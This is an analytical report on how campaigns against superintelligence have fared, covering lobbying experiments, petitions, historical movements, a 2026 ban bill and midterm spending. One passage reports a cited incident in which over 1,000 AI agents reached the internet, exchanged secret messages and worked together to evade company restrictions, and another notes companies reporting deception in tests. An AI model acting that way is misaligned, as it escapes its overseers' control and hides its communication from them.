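Personal messages may carry more weight because they take effort. Suppose 50 voters in a district care enough about banning superintelligence to spend an hour writing to their legislator. If a website reduces the hour to ten seconds, 400 supporters might send a message, including the original 50, and the legislator can't tell which of them are committed. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, based on a survey of state legislators, found that the number of messages made no difference to their responses on prominent issues and had a negative effect on less prominent ones.

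Form letters can still be useful. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that they take about a tenth as long as personal letters. A personal letter would therefore need more than ten times the effect to be a better use of a volunteer's time, and nobody knows how the effects actually compare.

Aides also judge letters partly by who sends them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), their position, how similar their wording was and who wrote them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for letters from people described only as constituents, and 29% for those from members of a non-profit citizens' group.

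The experiment was small, with 17 to 36 aides in each of these groups, and fewer than one in ten of the aides invited answered the survey. With 25 aides per group, the 28-point gap between employees and ordinary constituents would have a margin of error of about 27 points. The aides were also not clearly more likely to tell their boss about the employees' letters. Still, the result suggests that a nurse may do better writing to Congress about AI in the local hospital than writing as a member of PauseAI.

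Campaigns can also get people to act by giving them personal attention. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a health care group. Of those who got a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge. The share was 8.9% when the email mentioned the person's past contact with the group, and 11% when it quoted the person's own words from an earlier survey. A campaign that records what each supporter has said can therefore expect a better response to its emails than one that records only names.

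Frightening people may make them less likely to sign a petition. Magee also reports that Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change, and that some of the emails included a paragraph about the threat to the reader's health or food. The paragraph made readers more favourable to environmental policy, but 13% fewer people signed a petition when the threat was to their health and 15% fewer when it was to their food. Levine and Kline think that a personal threat makes people more protective of their own time and money. If warnings about extinction work the same way, they could increase support for a ban while reducing the number of people who ask for one.

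### What lawmakers get wrong about voters

More than 80% of the aides in the 2016 survey said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. But when asked to estimate support in their own district or state, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Aides who expected a close election were not much more accurate; those who expected their boss to win by only two points were still off by about 43 points on background checks.

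The aides tended to assume that voters agreed with them. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups were also less accurate about voters' views, which might mean that the groups had misled them or that aides who already held certain views sought out those groups. To measure the influence of money, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues gave aides a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the aides saw four statements, and the other half saw the same four plus a sensitive one, that they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given money to their boss's campaign. The first half agreed with 2.84 statements on average and the second with 3.30, which implies that about 45% agreed with the sensitive one. But the standard error was 27 percentage points, so the true share could be almost anything.

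In a field experiment described by the Scholars Strategy Network, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that people who called themselves donors got meetings in congressional offices more easily than ordinary constituents did. The donors were not famous or especially rich.

These results suggest that a campaign might gain more by showing legislators what their voters think than by gathering more signatures. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. An equal split of the sample across the state's 70 House districts would give about 150 people per district, enough to measure opinion to within about eight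 percentage points.

A national poll on superintelligence doesn't show a legislator what people in their own district think. The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 people averages fewer than five people per US House district. Polling 150 people in every district would take more than 65,000 interviews, though a campaign could start with the districts of a few undecided members.

Legislators who learn their voters' opinion may also tell colleagues, which would make the difference between the two halves smaller than the real effect. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data to account for this and at first concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error, because the corrected figures provided too little evidence that the information had spread.

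*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion. In two surveys described in MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to judge a hypothetical letter from a constituent. The policymakers tended to dismiss constituents who did not share their views.

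### Three emails and 22 phone calls

The best evidence that ordinary people can change a legislator's vote comes from two field experiments by Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University. For the first, published in 2009, Bergan worked with the American Cancer Society on a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. According to Bridge Michigan, Bergan randomly chose which state legislators the campaign would target, and the campaign then encouraged real constituents to email them. The emails increased support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that the result was statistically significant, with an average of just three emails per legislator.

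A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so getting three emails is proportionally the same as a US House member getting more than 700.

The second experiment tested whether calls from constituents affected legislators' votes on a bill requiring Michigan's public schools to have a policy against bullying. In 2011 a consulting firm phoned voters, told them about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Bergan and Rick Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls (Bergan 2015). Those assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

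The number of calls made no detectable difference. If that is right, a campaign would gain more votes by spreading its callers across more legislators. With 2,200 callers, it could expect to gain 12 votes by sending 22 calls to each of 100 legislators, but only four by sending 65 calls to each of about 34. The smallest number of calls per legislator was 22, so the experiment didn't test whether two or three would have been enough.

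Extra votes may also make no difference to the outcome. In a chamber of 100, 12 more votes would pass a bill that had 45, but would not change the result for a bill that had 30 or 60. *Writing Your Representatives* accounts for this and estimates that changing one outcome would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. Its 90% range for Congress is 810,000 to 17 million. Even that range may be too narrow, because the estimate is based on two state bills and assumes that each message adds to the effect of the others, an assumption the Michigan results don't support.

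### Lobbyists who changed nothing

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four field experiments, run between 2016 and 2018, that found no sign that lobbyists had changed legislators' public positions. The experiments tested expert information from lobbyists, not messages from constituents, so the results don't contradict Bergan's.

The first experiment included 81 legislators in the lower house of a southern state. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed them on related bills, but they were no more likely to cosponsor them. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, support rose by about 4 points. The legislators apparently found the information useful but trusted it more from someone who worked for them.

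The other three experiments were in a northern state, with about 200 legislators in each. A college lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators research on education funding. The outcome measured was whether they tweeted in support, and hardly any did. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted, so it is little evidence of whether lobbying works in private or while a bill is being drafted.

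Camp and colleagues also mention a 2020 field experiment by Alan Yan that compared calls from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. The staff's calls did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who made contact | What legislators received | What researchers measured | Result |
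|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | Constituents | About three emails | Votes on a smoking bill | Up 20 points |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Constituents | 22 to 65 calls | Final vote on a bullying bill | Up 11 to 12 points |
| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Researchers | A poll of their district | Votes on a spending plan | More votes in line with local opinion |
| Camp and colleagues, two states | Advocate and lobbyists | Policy research | Cosponsorship and tweets | No detectable effect |
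| Camp and colleagues, southern state | Legislative staffer | Policy research | Cosponsorship | Up about 4 points |

Legislators can learn something about the next election from voters' emails and a poll, but not from a lobbyist's fact sheet. That may be the main reason the results differ, but the experiments also measured different things. Legislators in practice have to vote, whereas one who likes a bill can easily not bother to tweet about it.

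Small samples make every figure in the table uncertain. Michigan's legislature has 148 seats. If researchers split that many legislators into two equal groups, and about 80% supported a bill, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Bergan and Cole reduced this uncertainty by grouping similar legislators before assigning them at random and by adjusting for past votes. Statistically significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate effects, because only large estimates reach significance. If the true effect were 5 points and the margin 13, a study would find a significant increase only if chance made the effect look more than twice its real size.

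Both bills Bergan studied were also fairly obscure. State legislators seldom hear from voters on such bills, and their parties may not have told them how to vote. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known, divisive issues. For one such issue, the North American Free Trade Agreement, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked the positions of members of Congress before the November 1993 vote in *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?* They found no evidence that members changed their positions when opinion in their districts changed, and suggest that interest groups mattered more.

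Organised opponents can cancel out a campaign's messages. If 500 voters call to support a ban on superintelligence and 500 call to say a ban would let China take the lead, the legislator learns only that voters are divided. Neither state experiment included a large opposing campaign, but AI companies' allies have a super PAC that could fund one.

Legislators often vote as their constituents would like, but this doesn't show that constituents persuaded them. *Lobbying and Democracy* notes a long debate about whether voters elect people who already agree with them, legislators respond to voters once in office, or parties produce the match. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. The results favoured the first explanation and gave little support to the idea that legislators follow opinion for fear of losing their seats.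 If the first explanation is right, a campaign against superintelligence would do better to help elect sympathetic candidates than to pressure unsympathetic ones.

### Petitions that oblige someone to reply

Some governments run petition systems that guarantee a response once enough people sign, but few petitions get that far. On the Downing Street website, 6% of petitions got a reply. On its successor, which set higher thresholds, only about 139 of 19,789 did, and about 20 qualified for a possible debate in Parliament. On the Obama White House's website, 1.6% reached the threshold for an official response. A reply or a debate doesn't mean the government did what the petitioners wanted. Members of Parliament (MPs) usually debate petitions in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, where they cannot pass a law. In 2016 they debated the huge petition for a second referendum on leaving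 the European Union, but no second referendum was held.

In 2015 more than 150,000 people signed a much smaller petition, the chef Jamie Oliver's call for a tax on sugary drinks. The government said it had no plans for one, but MPs debated the petition that November, and the chancellor announced a levy in March 2016. The petition may have helped, but Public Health England, the government's health agency, had recommended a tax on sugary products in the meantime.

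An MP may care more about where signatures come from than about the total. The political scientist Jack Blumenau compared MPs' participation in petition debates with Parliament's published counts of signatures from each constituency, and found that MPs were more likely to take part when more of their own constituents had signed. However, speaking in a debate carries much less political risk for an MP than defying the party in a vote, and an MP whose constituents care about a subject may have other reasons to speak about it.

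If 100,000 signatures are spread evenly over Britain's 650 constituencies, each MP has about 154 constituents who signed. A petition against the data centre near Great Torrington could have a tenth as many signatures and still include far more than 154 from one MP's constituency. This puts campaigns about superintelligence at a disadvantage, because the danger they describe is the same everywhere and gives no MP more reason to care than any other.

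### Did a march end the nuclear arms race?

Campaigners often cite earlier movements as evidence that public pressure can restrain a dangerous technology. Irreplaceable modelled its walkout on the nuclear freeze rally of 12 June 1982. It recalls that a million people filled New York's Central Park that day and claims that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

The freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks to make sure neither cheated. It never got that. In August 1982, two months after the march, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. Voters in eight states approved freeze measures that November, and the House passed a weaker resolution in May 1983, but the Senate voted it down. Late that year the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe,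 and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on them. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986.

The two countries started talks on long-range weapons within weeks of the Central Park march, but President Ronald Reagan had already proposed them in May. Their first big agreement of the decade was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, five and a half years after the march. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and would accept inspections.

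Irreplaceable's account is wrong if it means that the march led promptly to restraint, but it is plausible that protest contributed. Reagan's proposal came after two years of growing protest in America and Europe, and the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the peace movement helped push the administration towards negotiation. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev or to the Soviet Union's economic troubles. These explanations are compatible, since public pressure may have made Reagan more willing to deal with a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement.

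A popular demand can have little effect on an election. Before the 1984 presidential election, polls had found large majorities in favour of a nuclear freeze, and Walter Mondale supported one, but Reagan beat him in 49 of the 50 states. Many people who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about something else, much as voters in 2026 who feared AI still put the economy first.

### Europe turns against genetically modified crops

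Protesters in Europe got much closer to what they wanted. In the mid-1980s, few Europeans knew what genetically modified (GM) crops were. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more, which led to a Union-wide moratorium that lasted several years. The Union also tightened its labelling rules.

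The effect has lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on only about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But the victory was partial, because Europe has kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

The campaigners faced Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, which spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. The campaigners' protests were often small and theatrical, and some activists took over Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. This is encouraging for a movement that can get only hundreds of people to march.

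Events also helped them a great deal. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". GM crops arrived in Europe that year, and in February 1997 scientists in Scotland revealed Dolly the cloned sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly both made people less willing to trust experts about what they ate, though neither had anything to do with the safety of GM food. Newspapers also became more hostile.

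Governments and supermarkets then turned this distrust into policy. Green parties had joined several national governments, so campaigners had allies in office. European Union countries approved crops jointly, so a few reluctant ones could delay approval for all of them. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, campaigners got all the major British supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The supermarkets gave up very little, since the ingredients offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

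It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the protests. The timing suggests that campaigners were ready with an explanation and a demand when the food scares came. The AI movement may have had a similar opportunity in September 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in was still recent and insiders began to speak out.

### How AI differs

Shoppers could avoid GM soya by buying another brand, and supermarkets noticed. People can't boycott superintelligence in the same way because it isn't on sale, and the companies trying to build it already sell products that more than a billion people use. Investors also fund much of the work in the hope of future profits, so a drop in current sales threatens these companies less.

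A European country could keep GM seeds out of its fields whatever American farmers did, but it could not protect itself in the same way from a superintelligence that escaped human control in California or China. The governments that matter most, those with the leading AI companies, also have the most to lose by stopping first. A few reluctant governments could block a European crop approval, but AI companies don't need every country's permission to train a model.

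The nuclear freeze is closer to AI in that it needed two rivals to stop together. But the American and Soviet governments controlled their own weapons, and each could count many of the other's missile silos and submarines from space. Several private companies are racing to build superintelligence, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what is running inside. A freeze would also have left each side with thousands of warheads to deter the other, whereas a country that stops work on superintelligence has no such reassurance if its rival secretly continues.

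AI campaigners may also have less time than earlier movements did. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came more than five years after the march, and the European moratorium came about three years after GM crops arrived. But AI campaigners can cite support that neither earlier movement had, because executives of AI companies have signed a statement comparing the risk from their own technology to nuclear war.

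## What AI policy and AI companies have done since the campaigns began

In the nearly four years since the pause letter, governments have held summits, founded institutes to test AI models and argued over many bills. The heads of leading AI companies have called for a slower pace. Some of this resembles what campaigners wanted, but they weren't the only ones pushing for it.

### How to tell whether a campaign mattered

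A campaign has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the pause letter, so the next best approach is to ask what the campaign requested, what decision-makers did, whether they cited the campaign, and what else could explain their choice.

When a politician cites a campaign, that is only weak evidence that the campaign influenced them, because politicians also cite letters and petitions to justify decisions they had already made. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a campaign influenced a minister. If influenced ministers cite the campaign 60% of the time and others cite it 30%, a citation raises the chance of influence from 20% to only 33%.

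The more closely an outcome matches a campaign's request, the stronger the evidence can be that the campaign influenced it. Many people want AI to be safer, but few would independently propose a ban that lasts until scientists agree and the public consents.

### Summits instead of a pause

No laboratory paused after the 2023 letter, and no government forced one to. But in November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

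The institutes partly match a less famous request. Besides the pause, the letter's signatories wanted new regulators and public money for safety research.

Decision-makers also cited the campaigns. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. However, Sunak had announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, before the statement existed. He had also met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis six days before they signed it, and they could have made the same case to him in person. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after Brexit, and ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news.

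The statement probably had more effect on which dangers the summit discussed than on whether Britain held it. Without the statement, the prime minister might have found it harder to talk publicly about extinction.

The emphasis on safety did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in June.

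### ControlAI and the British parliamentarians

From late 2024, ControlAI's staff asked British parliamentarians for meetings, explained the risk of extinction and asked each one to support a short public statement. By May 2025 they had briefed more than 70, and about a third of them had agreed to support the statement. ControlAI's supporters could also use its website to send prewritten messages to their own representatives.

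By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, roughly 6% of the 1,750 or so people then serving in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI quotes Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary and prominent backer of the campaign, as warning that the risks of superintelligence could be "catastrophic—even existential".

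The evidence that ControlAI won these signatures is stronger than the evidence that any other campaign produced a law, because the parliamentarians signed the group's own text, often after meeting its staff. The constituents' messages can't explain all the signatures, since members of the House of Lords have no constituents. But the parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may already have been the most sympathetic, and there was no comparison group. When researchers randomly assigned American legislators to receive briefings from lobbyists, they found no effect on cosponsorship, though cosponsoring a bill is a bigger commitment than signing a statement.

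The signatories also asked for less than ControlAI wants. They warned that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, but they asked only for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which the governing Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 manifesto. Their signatures therefore shouldn't be counted as 100 votes for ControlAI's proposed ban.

Ministers had said in July 2024 that they would seek to legislate, but they had introduced no such bill by the time the number of signatories passed 100. The government answered that existing rules already covered AI. ControlAI had won over individual politicians without changing the government's position, which is common where ministers control most of the legislative timetable.

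### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. A New York state senator described the provision as "sweeping" and "last-minute" in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. US senators rewrote it to put federal broadband money at risk for states that regulated AI, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

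Campaigners had asked for exactly this. Common Sense Media delivered its petition of more than 60,000 names, and AI safety groups gave supporters scripts for calling senators, including one for thanking Republicans who already opposed the provision. The provision was also obscure, and many legislators had yet to take a public position on it. In experiments, constituents' calls had worked on this kind of issue.

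But much more powerful people also wanted Congress to drop the provision. CBN's *'AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human'* describes a bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers who urged it to do so. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. These officials had laws and budgets to protect, and many knew their senators personally. Children's safety groups, musicians and Steve Bannon opposed the provision too.

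Opponents had to persuade fewer senators than the final margin suggests. Republicans had 53 seats and Democrats 47, so if every Democrat opposed the provision, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once it was clearly going to lose, even its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to drop it. The senators who mattered were those who made defeat likely, such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who agreed to a five-year version with Cruz but abandoned the deal about a day later.

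Blackburn explained the decision by saying the provision could let big technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives. Tennessee already had a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Opposition from Republican governors seems to explain Republican votes better than calls from people worried about superintelligence do, although the calls may have helped show that the provision was unpopular.

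The result still helped campaigners against superintelligence. The provision would have blocked enforcement of laws that California and New York later passed, which set safety requirements for developers of the most capable models. But in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Campaigners have come closest to getting their central demand into law with a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

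On 23 September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The bill had no number that afternoon, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but it is now H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate.

The bill goes well beyond the Future of Life Institute's petition.

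| | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI to prohibit | Would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| When the prohibition could end | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Never |
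| Other advanced AI | No demand | A pause until a new federal department is running and has set rules |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison for people, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

The definition in the table comes from the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because it includes the words "matches or exceeds", a system that did most office work as well as an ordinary employee could fall under the ban, even if it didn't outperform the best human at anything. The petition's definition would not cover such a system.

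The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that. The pause would therefore cover every leading company's next big model. Stan explains that it would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

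This gives a president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked the law could shorten it by appointing allies who quickly wrote weak rules.

The bill also covers what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions. According to Roll Call, the bill would ban systems with these abilities, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. Interpreted strictly, the bill could affect existing models, since companies have reported deception in tests of their own products.

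Several AI company employees have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, saying it preferred a more measured approach.

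Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is another example of the collective action problem. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one. President Trump takes the opposite view of the race, saying that week, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins."

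### Who wanted the bill

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with the proposal. But few people have signed petitions for it. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 271 signatures when its organiser was hoping for 500, Amendment's *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 833, and the petition Courtney started had 645. Together that is 1,749 signatures, or about four people per House district, assuming nobody signed twice. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, also runs a petition for the bill (*Congress*) and may reach more people through its own members.

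Sanders and Casar announced the bill five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and a week before supporters started the two Resistbot petitions, so neither the resignation nor the petitions can have prompted it.

Earlier campaigns have a better claim to have influenced Sanders. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from Sanders' office, cited the 2023 pause letter. The first finding in the draft bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. So Sanders knew the campaigners' arguments well and used them in public months before he proposed a ban.

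The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied much more on recent incidents. It described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had found a way onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quoted promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not make their systems safe.

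Those promises may be an indirect result of the 2023 campaigns. Meta published its policy to meet the commitment it had made at the Seoul summit, which followed from the Bletchley summit. If the extinction statement helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda at Bletchley, it also indirectly helped bring about the promise Sanders quoted.

Congressman Casar's remark that AI was less regulated than the average food truck also resembles the Future of Life Institute's toolkit, which compares AI companies with a neighbourhood deli. This may only show that comparisons with food hygiene are popular, since critics of AI companies had been making similar ones for years.

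### What would have to happen for it to pass

ABC News reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

A Democratic majority in Congress would not be enough to enact a ban. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if all of those Democrats supported a ban, it would need the votes of four Republican senators to pass, and of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to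 override Trump's veto.

Progressives also want the bill to be a priority for Democrats considering a run for president in 2028, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Campaigners can use even a bill with no prospect of passing to make candidates take a position, and can hold the winner to it later.

A more modest bill with sponsors from both parties, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), may have a better chance of passing. It would require companies to keep the technical means to slow down or shut off their models, report serious incidents, and submit systems for testing before release. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a guide for people phoning their representatives, cites recent incidents and the July letter from AI company employees as reasons to support the bill.

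### Leading the Future and the midterms

Campaigners could also try to elect people who agreed with them. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wanted light regulation under a single set of national rules. Public First, an opposing network with significant backing from Anthropic, supported stronger safeguards. Smaller groups such as Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance also supported regulation.

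The industry's opponents outspent it in federal races. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by safety and populist groups at $44.4 million and by Leading the Future and its allies at $27.9 million. The totals depend on which groups count as AI groups. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives $79 million for both sides combined, compared with Gage's $72.3 million.

The table shows some of the most revealing races. The figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

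| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican (White counts almost $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
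| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

The Republican lost each of the last four races, regardless of which side the AI money supported. Democrats won almost everywhere that night, in what Hashim calls a win of historic proportions, so party explains these results better than AI spending does.

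The same caution applies to the pro-safety groups' best statistic. Gage reports that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. If each candidate had an 80% chance of losing anyway, all 11 would lose about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). At 90%, the figure rises to 31%. These calculations assume that the races are independent, but in a landslide the same change in national mood affects every race, which makes 11 losses more likely.

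Leading the Future's results should be interpreted with similar care. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A group that backed 18 certain winners and two candidates who lost close races would have a 90% success rate without changing the outcome of any race.

The New York primary result is harder to attribute to party, since every candidate was a Democrat. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the state laws that the Senate's 2025 vote had left states free to pass. He lost even though Public First, which supported him, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. The industry gained little from his defeat, however, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

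### Did AI decide any votes?

In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but they could name as many major factors as they liked. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. In Hashim's view, AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local contests.

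AI money was also a small part of outside spending on House and Senate races. That spending totaled $3.69 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so Gage's $72.3 million was about 2% of it.

Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centres, taking the side opposed to the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats win key races. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". People vote against data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise as well as AI itself. These votes could slow the race by making computing power scarcer, but they don't show that voters want a ban on superintelligence.

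The backlash changed how the industry spent its money. In late October, Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that AI super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

QuitGPT's organisers had tried to bring this about by assembling more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse Leading the Future's support. Senator Edward Markey, Casar and Representative Pat Ryan took the pledge. All three already favoured tougher rules, so the super PAC would probably not have helped them anyway. A pledge from a politician the super PAC already supported would be much better evidence that its money had become a political liability.

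### Have the companies changed course?

Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation in September. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar published their bill, technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act.

The companies kept releasing models. In November, OpenAI announced new models (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also announced new models that month (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and its stock market launch gave it another $81 billion to compete with.

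These releases don't prove that the executives were insincere. Amodei and Altman can want a rule that slows everyone down and still refuse to slow down alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Releases also lag behind development. The companies had presumably done much of the work on their November models by September, and a slowdown in training that started then might not show up in releases until 2027.

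It makes more sense to look for actions a company would take only if it wanted a slowdown, such as supporting a specific bill that binds it, promising to pause if its rivals do, or no longer funding people who oppose regulation. The leading companies differ on the last of these. Anthropic backed Public First, while OpenAI's president, though not the company itself, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

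Anthropic's spending is stronger evidence of its views than a public statement, but the company might also benefit from safety rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Altman's remark about political money was about whether it worked, and does not show that OpenAI's leaders now want the rules that Leading the Future opposed.

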